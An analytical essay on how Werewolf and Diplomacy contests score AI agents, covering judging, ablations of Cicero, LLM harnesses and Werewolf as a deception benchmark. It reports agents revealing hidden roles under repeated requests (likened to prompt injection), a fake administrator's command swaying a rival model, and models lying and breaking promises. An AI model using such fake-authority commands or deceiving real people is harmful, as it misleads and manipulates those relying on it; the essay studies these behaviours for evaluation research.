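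The agent mille, by Katsuki Ohto, used no language model. Ohto took a program he had written for the protocol division in 2017 and added a translator between the protocol and English. The translator compared each incoming sentence with prepared templates and treated it as silence if no template was similar enough. The comparison could take more than ten seconds per sentence, so the longer time limit introduced for language models helped mille too. The translator also misread many sentences as role claims or reports from a seer, which undermined the old program's reasoning.

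The human judges placed mille last on all five criteria, by a wide margin. Yet it had a higher villager-weighted win rate, at 47.7 per cent, than GPTaku, yharada and Character-Lab, all of which used language models. By the unweighted share of games won, which the organisers list as the "macro" average, it beat only Character-Lab.

The difference comes from how the weighted column was calculated. Kano and colleagues describe it as an average of the win rates in each role, with the villager role counted twice. That gives mille

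(37.5 + 33.3 + 2 × 60.0 + 31.3)/5 = 44.4 per cent

for possessed, seer, villager and werewolf. The published 47.7 per cent fits weights of 1, 1, 6 and 3 instead, which are the numbers of players with those roles in the 13-player game. The other teams' figures fit the same weights. With the villager role counted twice, mille falls back to seventh place, ahead of Character-Lab only. Its apparent lead over three language-model teams is therefore best treated as an error in the table.

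Even so, mille won as many games as yharada and only two fewer than GPTaku, and differences that small could easily be luck. The breakdown by role helps to explain how an agent that talked so badly came so close:

| Role | mille's win rate, % | All agents' win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 60 | 59 |
| Seer | 33 | 59 |
| Werewolf | 31 | 41 |
| Possessed | 38 | 41 |

As a villager, mille did as well as the average agent. A villager has no secret information to share and only one vote, and wins whenever its teammates find the werewolf. Mille won only 5 of 15 games as a seer, who has to convince the others of what it has learned. The sample is small, but a poor talker should do worst in this role. This is hard to see in an overall win rate because two of the five players in every game are villagers. Results for each role would be more informative if the organisers could run enough games.

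The results should also be compared with those of random voting. In the five-player game, a random first vote finds the werewolf one time in five. If it misses, three players remain after the night's attack, and a random second vote finds the werewolf one time in three. The villagers' side would therefore win 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15 of games, or 47 per cent. In the contest it won 71 of 120, or 59 per cent, so the agents' discussion and voting helped to find werewolves, but not by much.

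Criterion D, which assessed whether an agent's actions matched its talk, agreed best with winning. The three agents that the judges ranked highest on it also won the most games, while yharada, the most natural speaker, won fewer than half of its games. This supports criterion D as a sign of competent play, but the game logs also show who won, which may have influenced how the judges rated players' decisions.

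### Thirteen players and identical copies

Only six teams entered the 13-player track, so the organisers filled the remaining places with copies of those agents. They ran only 13 games. Every agent played the medium, bodyguard and possessed once each, and nearly all played the seer once, so most win rates for special roles are 0 or 100 per cent.

The copies provide an unplanned test of how much luck affects each measure:

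| Agent | Games won out of 13, by copy | Average human rank for naturalness, by copy (1–13) |
|---|---|---|
| sunamelli | 4, 8, 8 | 4.00, 3.95, 3.85 |
| kanolab-nw | 6, 8, 6 | 6.17, 6.57, 7.27 |
| CanisLupus | 6, 6 | 6.07, 5.52 |
| Character-Lab | 2, 4 | 7.47, 6.75 |
| mille | 2, 6 | 10.45, 10.07 |
| CamelliaDragons | 6 | 10.82 |

One copy of sunamelli won twice as many games as another, and one copy of mille won three times as many as the other, but the judges ranked the copies much closer together. Judged quality was therefore far more repeatable than win rate, at least with so few games. Repeatable scores can still measure the wrong thing, as the judges' opinion of sUper IL's random votes showed.

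CamelliaDragons ran on GPT-4o and did reasonably well with five players, but with 13 the judges ranked it below both copies of mille on all six criteria. Its average rank was close to 13 on most of them, so it must have come last in nearly every game. Kano and colleagues don't explain this. A technical fault seems more likely than a loss of ability, since kanolab-nw used the same model without a similar drop. CamelliaDragons still won 6 of 13 games, as many as either copy of CanisLupus, because its teammates could win without it.

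The werewolves' side won nine of the 13 games, but the larger game also favours werewolves by design. If everyone voted at random and the bodyguard never saved anyone, the villagers' side would win about 21 per cent of games. It won four, or 31 per cent, and 13 games are too few to distinguish that from random voting. The result is therefore not clear evidence of skilful deception or poor cooperation among villagers.

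### GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges

The organisers also had two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, judge the 2025 games. Each model received the game log, the character profiles and one criterion, and had to rank all the players without ties. Kano and colleagues report that the human and automatic rankings correlate well, though the order differs in places.

GPT-5 was a better substitute for human judges than GPT-4o, however. In the 13-player track, the correlation between the published average ranks that GPT-5 and the human judges gave for naturalness on the same ten games is 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For GPT-4o it is 0.67, and most of that comes from the three agents that people ranked lowest, CamelliaDragons and the two copies of mille. Among the other ten agents, GPT-5's correlation is still 0.95, while GPT-4o's is about −0.4, so GPT-4o could identify very bad conversation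 but was no help in ranking the rest.

GPT-4o might be biased toward its own text. On average, it ranked the copies of kanolab-nw, which used GPT-4o, as more natural than those of sunamelli, which used GPT-4.1, while people and GPT-5 ranked sunamelli higher. But GPT-4o also put CamelliaDragons joint last, so a bias toward its own style can't fully explain its rankings.

The logs given to the judge models included each player's hidden role and team name, as well as the winning side, which could have biased their judgments. A stricter test would remove the team names and the result before the models assess whether a player's actions made sense. It would also be useful to give the models sUper IL's games from 2023 and check whether they detect that the votes were random.

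Human judges may not be neutral either. Members of Yoshinobu Kano's laboratory helped evaluate the games, according to the 2025 acknowledgements, and two of the entrants, kanolab-nw and yharada, came from that laboratory. The rankings show no clear sign of favouritism. The judges ranked yharada first for naturalness, but so did GPT-5 on the same games, and kanolab-nw got a middling rank.

### Failures in the transcripts

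The game logs show faults that neither type of score reflects well. In 2025 many agents left questions unanswered, even when another player had addressed them by name. Some ignored role claims that should have changed their view of the game. Others repeated themselves, or said it was quiet before anyone had had a turn to speak that day. Kano and colleagues saw such problems less often in five-player games than in 13-player games, which had more relationships to track. They also found little of the teamwork they had hoped to see when werewolves whispered to each other.

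Agents also tended to agree, one after another, with whatever someone had just said. In a game from the winter contest, two of the three remaining players kept urging everyone to vote for Agent 3, who had been out of the game since the day before. The werewolf, the only one keeping track of who was still alive, pointed this out, but the other two repeated the proposal.

狩野 and colleagues report that repeated requests from another player also got some agents to reveal their hidden roles. They compare this to prompt injection, in which someone gets a language model to ignore its instructions by giving it new ones. An agent could win this way without working out who was lying, and the trick would probably fail against people.

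An experiment by Watanabe and Kano shows how easily language models can sway one another. They had 13 copies of GPT-4o discuss two plans known only as "Plan 000" and "Plan 111". Four copies argued for one plan in a warm, encouraging tone, four argued for the other by arousing anxiety, and the remaining five voted. The encouraging side got 168 of 200 votes when the question was which plan to choose, but the side arousing anxiety got 177 of 200 when the question was which plan not to choose. The plans had no content, so the votes depended on whether the tone suited the question.

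Watanabe and Kano then gave their contest agent, kanolab-nw, the ability to cast suspicion on a chosen player at the end of the game day. They concluded that openly asking for votes against a player worked better than hinting at unease, especially when several agents asked. A high win rate against such opponents may reflect their readiness to do as asked more than an agent's skill in persuasion.

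### Keeping old agents in the pool

An old entrant that stays the same can show how much a new method adds. The agent am, entered in 2023, was an updated version of one that had come second in the 2018 natural-language contest. Of the six Japanese-language agents, it scored best for matching its actions to what it said and worst for expressive language. The organisers concluded that language models had greatly improved the wording, but that carefully written rules still led to more coherent actions.

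A shared name alone doesn't provide this continuity, because the program behind it can change. Mille used a small language model in the 2024 international contest and had the lowest win rate in both languages. In the winter contest, a version built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model won 51 per cent of its games, the third-best result of seven. The 2025 version was the old protocol program with a translator. CanisLupus has changed just as much, from prepared sentences in 2019 to Gemini 1.5 Flash in the winter contest and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Its win rate rose from 50 per cent in the winter contest to 67 per cent in 2025, but the opponents and the language of the contest also changed.

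The rule-based mille would make a better fixed opponent than most of its rivals because it doesn't depend on a commercial model that the provider may change or withdraw. The organisers could keep a copy and run it every year. But mille plays with a translator that garbles the other players' statements, so beating it would be weak evidence of how language models compare with a 2017 agent that can follow the conversation. A match in the protocol language would be a fairer test. Language models could easily write the protocol's few statement types, and win rates there would measure their reasoning about roles separately from their fluency.

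## Which part of a Diplomacy program earns its score

In the 2025 Werewolf contest, the rule-based agent mille talked worse than every rival and still won 44 per cent of its games. Diplomacy can also reward a program that negotiates badly. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier AI successes came in games such as chess and poker, where communication has no value. They built Cicero to play Diplomacy because players have to win the trust of people who have good reason to trust no one.

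A Diplomacy program has to move armies and fleets as well as negotiate, and one with excellent tactics may win without persuading anybody. When a new program scores higher than an old one, the score alone does not show which ability improved. Researchers can find out with an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributed to the score. Diplomacy suits this method because the game still works when nobody can send messages.

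### Structured messages and a shared tactical module

Suppose England wants Germany's fleet in the Skagerrak to take Sweden, and offers support from its own fleet in Norway. In DAIDE's structured format, England could send two proposals:

```
PRP (XDO ((GER FLT SKA) MTO SWE))
PRP (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (GER FLT SKA) MTO SWE))
```

PRP means "I propose", XDO means "carry out this order", MTO means "move to" and SUP means "support". Germany can accept or reject each proposal. England could also suggest an alliance against Russia with `PRP (ALY (ENG GER) VSS (RUS))`. These messages name exact orders, so software can check after the turn whether both sides kept their word.

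English messages are much harder to check. When Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated 8,878 utterances from human games, about half expressed no intention to make a move. Only 598 specified a move completely, and most of the rest left out details such as which unit would go where.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest for programs that bargain, ran a Diplomacy event from 2017 to 2019. All entrants used the same tactical module to choose their moves, and teams wrote only the part that negotiated. The organisers could therefore compare each entry with the same module playing without negotiation. Dave de Jonge and colleagues reported in *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (2018) that no entry from 2017 or 2018 did significantly better than the module without negotiation.

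The 2017 event still produced a ranking, published on the *BANDANA* results page of IIIA-CSIC, the Spanish research institute that developed the software. Frigate, by Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita of Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology, came first. Without the baseline that did not negotiate, this result would have looked like evidence of skilful negotiation. The 2018 event had no winner. Kawata and Fujita won in 2019, but the win alone does not show how much their program gained from negotiating.

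These results are better evidence about the early algorithms than about Diplomacy itself. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), of DeepMind, reported that Diplomacy agents cooperated better when they could negotiate agreements, and that punishing broken promises helped keep them honest. The negotiation competition has since moved on to other games. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) announces a two-player challenge in which agents try to mislead their opponents.

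### Strong play without messages

Most of the progress before Cicero came in no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the first neural network for the game learned by imitating the moves in 150,000 games and was far better than the best hand-written program. Later programs added search and learning through self-play. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* notes that one of them, SearchBot, played no-press games anonymously on the site webDiplomacy and ranked in the top 2 per cent of players.

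Bakhtin and colleagues describe an algorithm, trained only by self-play, that reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, because it had not learned how human allies expect one another to behave. Researchers therefore trained later programs, including Meta AI's Diplodocus in 2022, to find strong moves without straying too far from human play.

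Players can still cooperate in no-press Diplomacy, where they send no messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes an expert player on a game in which Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early, which no-press players would often see as an act of war. The player also says that an opening Diplodocus used as Germany commits so completely to one alliance that he still does not play it in full. A program can thus offer and test an alliance through its moves, so an ablation that removes messages measures the value of language, not of cooperation as a whole.

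Cicero has since become a baseline for no-press play. *DipLLM* (2025) tested a fine-tuned language model in games where one agent controlled a single power and copies of its opponent controlled the other six. In the first comparisons, every program played without search to save time, so the results reflect what the models learned in training. A further test against Cicero with search comes closer to comparing complete programs.

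### How Cicero connects its plans and messages

Meta AI's *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades and cooperates with people* divides the program's work into four steps:

1. Cicero predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planner refines these predictions and chooses intended actions for Cicero and the player it is talking to.
3. A language model writes several possible messages that fit those actions.
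4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Meta trained it on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. The planner determines what the model proposes, so the model does not need to calculate which moves are legal or wise.

The planner assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do. It looks for the strategy π that maximises

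u(π) − λD(π, τ),

where u is the expected result, τ is the imitation model's prediction of what a person would do after this conversation, and D measures how far π departs from τ. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.) A large λ keeps the strategy close to human habits. In each round of the calculation, the planner gives every action a a weight of τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is its estimated value, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

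Suppose the imitation model gives England an 80 per cent chance of withdrawing and a 20 per cent chance of attacking, and attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. With λ = 0.1, the attack's weight is 0.2 × e, or 0.54, against 0.8 for withdrawing, so the planner raises the chance of an attack to 40 per cent. If a hostile message from England had led the imitation model to predict an attack with 60 per cent probability, the planner would raise that to 80 per cent. Messages therefore influence Cicero's plans by changing the imitation model's predictions. Cicero uses a smaller λ when choosing its own orders, so the conversation affects its predictions about other players more than its own choices.

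Cicero played 40 games between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, against 12.4 per cent for its human opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five.

The claim that Cicero scored "more than double the human average" is correct, but the figure partly reflects the scoring rule. Unless someone won outright, games ended after the 1908 turns, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. If the seven players finished with 12, 8, 6, 4, 4, 0 and 0 centres, the leader would get 144/276, or 52 per cent of the score, for 35 per cent of the centres. The shares in a game add up to 100 per cent, so seven equal players would average 14.3 per cent each. Cicero scored 1.8 times that, and every point it gained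 lowered its opponents' average.

### Meta's own tests of the dialogue

Bakhtin and colleagues tested several parts of Cicero separately, using Diplomacy experts to judge or label the messages:

| Part | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Board and plan supplied to the language model | 126 game situations | 37% of messages of notably high quality, against 21% without either |
| Filter for nonsense | 362 examples | Detected 83% of nonsensical messages |
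| Filter for contradicting the plan | 1,013 messages | Detected 65% of contradictions and removed 24% of all messages |
| Filter for strategic value | 127 situations | Experts preferred accepted messages to rejected ones 62% of the time |

Cicero's messages matched its intended moves more often when its language model received the plan. The rate was 93 per cent with both the board and the plan, 83 per cent with the board alone and 76 per cent with neither.

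In another example, the planner chose different moves depending on what the other player wrote. Cicero, as France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85 per cent chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its fleet. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90 per cent chance of an attack and attacked first. When England agreed but demanded that Cicero leave two provinces undefended, Cicero withdrew its fleet and kept its armies where they were.

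This is good evidence that conversation changes what Cicero does, and that its messages suit its plans. But none of these tests measures how many points the conversation earns. The obvious way to measure this is to enter the same planner in the same league without its dialogue model. On Reddit, the Meta team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said it had not tried this with people because a silent agent would probably frustrate them, lose their cooperation and quickly reveal itself as an AI.

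That is a reasonable concern, but it also means that a silent Cicero could lose because it couldn't persuade anyone or because people refused to work with a player who ignored them. A better control would send polite messages with no strategic content, though people might soon notice those too.

### Two dozen games with annotated messages

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured the conversation itself. They ran 24 games in which humans filled 69 places and Cicero filled 99, with more than 200 hours of human play. The human players knew that some of the players were programs. Each turn, they entered their planned orders before talking, and they marked every message they sent or received as honest or deceptive. The games produced 27,665 messages.

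The researchers trained software to extract the proposed moves from English, and then compared three things: the orders a player planned, the moves the messages mentioned and the orders the player finally gave. They defined two events:

- **Persuasion:** another player suggests a move that was not in the recipient's original plan, and the recipient makes it.
- **Broken commitment:** a player promises a move, or agrees to one, and does not make it.

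England has persuaded Germany if Germany planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it. Germany has broken a commitment if it agrees to go to Sweden but attacks Norway instead.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that changed the recipient's move, % | Messages with a broken commitment, % |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1 | 1.5 |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6 | 1.2 |
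| Cicero to human | 10.9 | 0.76 |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0 | 0.57 |

Cicero was about half as successful as people at persuading people. Both made suggestions in roughly 8 per cent of their messages, or about 560 by Cicero and 180 by people, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck. The figures for broken commitments are less reliable, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real.

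Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 59 per cent of the places and would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. Supply centres are better evidence of its strength. Cicero finished with more centres than people did when playing each of the seven powers, and averaged 6.0 across the powers, compared with 3.3 for people. But people also had to record their plans and label messages during ten-minute turns, which may have lowered their totals.

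Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero is excellent at strategy but has not mastered communication. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends partly on the set-up, because people looking for a bot may distrust its suggestions however good they are. Players became fairly good at identifying Cicero by the end of a game, and they suspected 14.4 per cent of its messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people. They also labelled 5.3 per cent of their own messages to Cicero as lies, against 2.0 per cent of those they sent to one another.

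The definition of persuasion also misses some useful messages. If Cicero reassures a neighbour who already planned to stay peaceful, and the neighbour does so, the exchange doesn't count as persuasion because no order changed. Cicero's messages may therefore have protected it from attacks in ways the measure cannot detect.

### Cicero's games against itself

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran an ablation in which copies of Cicero played 180 games against one another. In every game, three copies could communicate and four could not. The three exchanged either ordinary English, only the messages that discussed moves, or random messages from old games, which looked like conversation but were unrelated to the current game.

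Language made almost no difference to the score. In the best condition, where only messages about moves got through, a player gained an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95 per cent range −0.5 to 0.9). The choice of country mattered much more, with a player gaining 2.8 centres by playing France instead of Russia.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that Cicero's score comes mainly from strategy. It also shows why a Diplomacy test has to balance or fix which countries a program plays, since a program that drew France unusually often would look much better than it was. But the result comes from games in which copies of Cicero talked to one another, rarely took one another's suggestions, and played alongside a majority who could not communicate at all. Cicero persuaded people somewhat more easily, so its messages may help it more against them. Neither team removed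 the language from games with people, so we don't know how much more.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe a limitation that could explain the small effect. Cicero considers only how a conversation will affect moves in the current turn, not how it might build or damage a relationship over several game years. Human players do much of their most valuable negotiating over that longer period.

### Language models that read the board as text

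General-purpose language models handle tactics and conversation in one system, so researchers can't just remove a dialogue module. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built a harness that lets these models play full-press Diplomacy without special training.

Much of the harness's work is describing the board, so it does some of the map reading that a human player would do alone. For an Italian army in Venice, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units, the nearest supply centres that Italy does not control and the shortest route to each. It also lists every legal move, and keeps a private diary and a record of the model's stance toward each rival. If a model repeatedly fails to give a valid order, its unit stays where it is.

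To compare models, the researchers had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, so that the country and opponents were the same for every model. Games stopped in 1925 at the latest. The score is the number of years survived plus the number of supply centres, with a bonus for winning early. Based on the published scores, years appear to be counted from 1900. If so, a model that reaches 1925 with 10 centres gets 25 + 10 = 35 points, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres gets 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

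| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The scores in the 2025 preprint by Duffy and colleagues separate strong models from weak ones, but not the top six from one another. Survival alone accounts for 25 points, which makes the gaps look smaller than they are. If both models survived every game, o3 earned about 16 points from centres and early wins, and Gemma 3 earned about 4.

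Changing the prompt had a very large effect. Models tended to leave their units in place, so Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive sets of instructions. In the last, they told the model that holding would never win and that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9 per cent of the time with the original prompt, and 45.8, 40.8 and 24.1 per cent of the time with the three new versions.

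With those instructions, the same model, Devstral-Small, won nine of ten games as France instead of three, and captured nearly twice as many centres. Even with so few games, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Some of the strategic insight came from the people who wrote the prompt, so Duffy and colleagues used a simpler prompt with little advice when they compared models.

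Replaying one turn many times made it possible to test individual parts of the prompt with about an eightieth of the computing needed for full games. Three changes made Devstral-Small's orders succeed more often: repeating the legal moves in a short list, adding an explanation and 12 examples of support orders, and removing the history of earlier orders. The explanation of support mostly improved ordinary moves and had little effect on support orders. Removing the history helped because old orders tended to influence the model. These tests measure how often orders succeed, so they don't show whether the orders were good ones.

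### Do promises and lies win games?

Duffy and colleagues also removed all messages. In full-press games o3 beat Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, but without messages its lead grew to 3.1, which was statistically significant. However, the experiment does not establish that messages changed the gap. The published probabilities imply standard errors of about 2.4 points for the first lead and 1.3 for the second, so the increase of 2.45 points is less than one standard error of the difference between the two leads. It is still possible that, as Duffy and colleagues had suggested, o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies.

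In 2025, the technology publication Every ran *AI Diplomacy*, a project in which 18 models competed on a public stream. Every announced in its headline article that the most successful models had learned to lie, deceive and betray. A link between lying and winning would not show that lying caused the wins, since a strong model may be good at both. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) examines the relationship on a larger scale by using a language model to label the tactics in players' messages. It has the same problem, because a player who is already winning may talk differently from one who is losing.

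The promises that Duffy and colleagues tracked don't suggest that betrayal raises scores much. Of the four models they examined, Kimi-K2 broke the most promises, at 51.2 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest, at 35.2 per cent, but the two scored almost the same in the main comparison. Many of the broken promises may not have been lies. The models broke between 66 and 76 per cent of their promises of support, but they often wrote invalid support orders, and the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

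In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile powers, all controlled by Mistral-Small. Lies changed a rival's stated attitude 11 per cent of the time. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31 per cent of the time. A model could therefore appear to be a good negotiator by exploiting a weakness that people do not share. The experiment targeted only one model and measured stated attitudes, so it provides little evidence about which method would win games.

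### Contests between prompts

Softmax's *Cogplomacy* goes further than the harness experiments, since every language-model player runs on Claude and entrants supply only the prompt. On one day's leaderboard, seven entries had ratings between 850 and 1,158. Because the model is the same, those differences must come from the prompts or from luck. The league resembles the old negotiation contest, which fixed the tactics and varied the negotiation, but a prompt can change both.

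Softmax keeps some useful controls. It hides the entrants' names, assigns the powers by a random seed and offers two scripted agents as baselines. Players can attach pledges that software can check, such as a promise to stay out of a province, and the game records each broken pledge as a "stab". These pledges restore some of DAIDE's precision while still letting players write in ordinary English. Running the same prompts with messages switched off would show how much of an entry's rating depends on talk.

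*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating language models outside Diplomacy, uses a similar test, repeating the same negotiations with and without the other side's written messages. The messages hardly improved the models' estimates of what kind of opponent they faced, and did not help them get better deals. The models tended to overreact to hints in the wording, which they could already have obtained in a simpler form.

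Even a careful ablation can favour one model over another. *Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), which replicated an earlier negotiation study, found that changing the prompt's components affected models differently. The original study used a configuration chosen for GPT-4, which could put other models at a disadvantage. The optimised Diplomacy prompts may have the same problem, since Duffy and colleagues tested their components only on Devstral-Small.

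## What Werewolf scores say about deception in language models

Cicero won at Diplomacy mainly through its moves, so its score is weak evidence of how well it persuades. In Werewolf, players only talk, vote and use their night-time powers, and a werewolf who fails to hide its role usually loses. When Google DeepMind added the game to Kaggle Game Arena in February 2026, Kelly presented it as a safety test as well as a contest. Models play both sides, so the game tests how well they detect manipulation and how well they deceive, "without the stakes of real-world deployment". Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues add that it can show how well a model would work as a safeguard against bad actors.

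Werewolf scores are evidence about deception in language models only if a win reflects skill at deceiving or detecting deception, and that skill matters outside the game. Evidence for the first condition is mixed, and there is very little for the second.

### Game Arena and its current leaderboard

Google launched Game Arena in August 2025 with chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* argued for games over fixed tests because models may simply remember the tests' answers. The harnesses and game environments are open source, so anyone can read the prompts and rules.

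The Werewolf version has eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor who protects one player each night, and four ordinary villagers. The software records every event and which players may see it. Each model receives the events it may see and an instruction to put its team's victory above its own survival. It writes private reasoning before it speaks or votes. If it repeatedly answers in a format the software cannot read, it forfeits the turn.

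Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 games with leading models of February 2026 and used an equilibrium rating to split each model's score by role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did well on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost points as the seer, perhaps because they could not share what they knew without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini lost points in every role. A model can therefore rank low at Werewolf because it fails to convince other players when it tells the truth.

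The platform's current overall ranking does not include Werewolf. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, combined the results of 39 models in ten other games, giving each game equal weight. These are the top five:

| Model | Elo rating, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 283.6 |

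Under the Elo formula, Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead predicts a score of about 59 per cent against the runner-up. The games in this ranking closest to Werewolf are Bargaining and Word Association. In Bargaining, two models exchange offers and messages without knowing how much the other values each item. In Word Association, a model gives clues to a copy of itself. Neither game has hidden traitors, so first place in this ranking is not evidence of skill at deception.

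As planned, the organisers have also run fewer matches for lopsided pairs. The eight two-player games needed 61.9 per cent fewer matches than they would have with a fixed number per pair.

Google owns Kaggle, and Google's models lead both the overall ranking and the Werewolf results. Outsiders can look for bias because the harnesses are open and the game records are published. Gemini 3 Pro finished eighth of ten in the platform's poker results, which also counts against simple favouritism.

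### What goes into a win

The chance of winning depends heavily on the role and the rules. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) simulated 100,000 games with the same eight roles in which the players exchanged no information, and the villagers won 1.2 per cent. In a second simulation, the seer announced every werewolf it found and the others always believed it, and the villagers won every game. If the village exiled one player at random every day and the doctor never saved anyone, it would win about 23 per cent of games. The villagers in the first simulation probably did much worse because exiling a player required a majority, which scattered votes rarely produce.

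Results from other versions vary as much. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 games, of which werewolves won 70, villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. Clocktower Radio ranks models at Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated game related to Werewolf in which a good team plays against an evil one. Its ten highest-rated models all won more often on the good team than on the evil one. A 60 per cent win rate as a deceiver would be below average in *WOLF* and very good on Clocktower Radio.

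Models with similar ratings can also have different strengths. On Clocktower Radio, Kimi K2.6 is rated 1747 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro 1743. Kimi won 76 per cent of its games as good and 74 per cent as evil, while MiMo won 88 per cent as good and 58 per cent as evil. Kimi seems to be better at deceiving and MiMo at detecting deception, so the rating seems to be a poor measure of deception. These percentages come from 34 and 26 games respectively, so luck could explain much of the difference.

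Team-mates complicate the result further, because a werewolf can play well and still lose when its partner gives itself away. Many organisers avoid this by filling each side with copies of one model. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, used this method in 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to winning 92 per cent of their games. That is a large improvement in seven months. Part of it may come from better lying and part from better detecting lies, since the rating covers both sides.

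Making each team from copies of one model creates another problem, because players may recognise the other team by its writing style. Bailis and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro play ten games against GPT-4, with one model as the werewolves and the other as the villagers in each game. GPT-4 wrote longer and more formal statements, which Gemini's villagers found suspicious. Both models seemed able to use the difference in style to identify the other team, which lets villagers find the werewolves without catching a lie. Mixing models within each team would remove this clue but bring back the problem of uneven team-mates.

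The rules for taking turns matter too. In *Werewolf Arena*, players bid from 0 to 4 for the right to speak, where 0 means "I would like to observe" and 4 means that someone has addressed them directly. As werewolves, GPT-4 players bid high and spoke 3.13 times per round on average, compared with 1.75 for Gemini, so they gave the villagers more material to examine. A fixed speaking order would not have let them choose how often to speak. Game Arena's software lets the organisers switch between speaking in a circle and speaking all at once, and between open and simultaneous voting, so they could measure how much these rules change the ranking.

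Persuasion is the part of winning that most resembles deception, and researchers can measure it more directly than by counting victories. Bailis and colleagues asked every player for a trial vote after each statement and recorded who changed their mind. In one game the seer, Ginger, exposed a werewolf, Derek, and the village split over which of them to believe. Derek invented a role and accused someone else, which made one more villager suspect Derek. The doctor still doubted Ginger and changed sides only when another player supported her.

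The seer in that game needed to persuade other players of something true. When GPT-4o's seers exposed a werewolf, the village exiled it 90.9 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for GPT-3.5. These percentages rest on very few cases, but they suggest that persuasive skill helps honest players as well as liars. A trial vote shows only whether a statement worked, so researchers need a separate check to establish whether it was a lie.

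Prompts can help one side in Werewolf and hurt the other. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) used the rules of *Werewolf Arena* and added prompts that helped models choose a strategy to suit the conversation. Werewolves won more often with these prompts, but the prompts could harm villagers, and one model did worse in that role. A harness that coaches its players could therefore make models look more deceptive even if the models have not changed.

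### When the villagers improve

A werewolf's win rate also depends on how well the other players detect lies, so scores from different years are hard to compare. In the five-player game, the lone werewolf wins by surviving two votes. If the villagers of 2025 voted out a certain model 25 per cent of the time on the first day and, when it survived, 40 per cent of the time on the second, the model would win 0.75 × 0.60 = 45 per cent of its games.

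By 2026 the villagers run on newer models that compare what players claim with how they vote. They catch the same werewolf 40 per cent of the time on the first day and, if it survives, 55 per cent of the time on the second. The werewolf tells the same lies as well as before, but it now wins 0.60 × 0.45 = 27 per cent of its games.

Suppose a new model is better at lying. The villagers of 2025 would catch it 20 and 30 per cent of the time, and those of 2026 catch it 30 and 50 per cent of the time:

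| Werewolf | Wins against 2025 villagers | Wins against 2026 villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 45% | 27% |
| New model | 56% | 35% |

The new model deceives both the 2025 and the 2026 villagers more often than the old model does. But the best published score fell from 45 per cent in 2025 to 35 per cent in 2026, so a reader who compares the two may conclude that models have become less deceptive. Testing each new model against the 2025 villagers would prevent this mistake.

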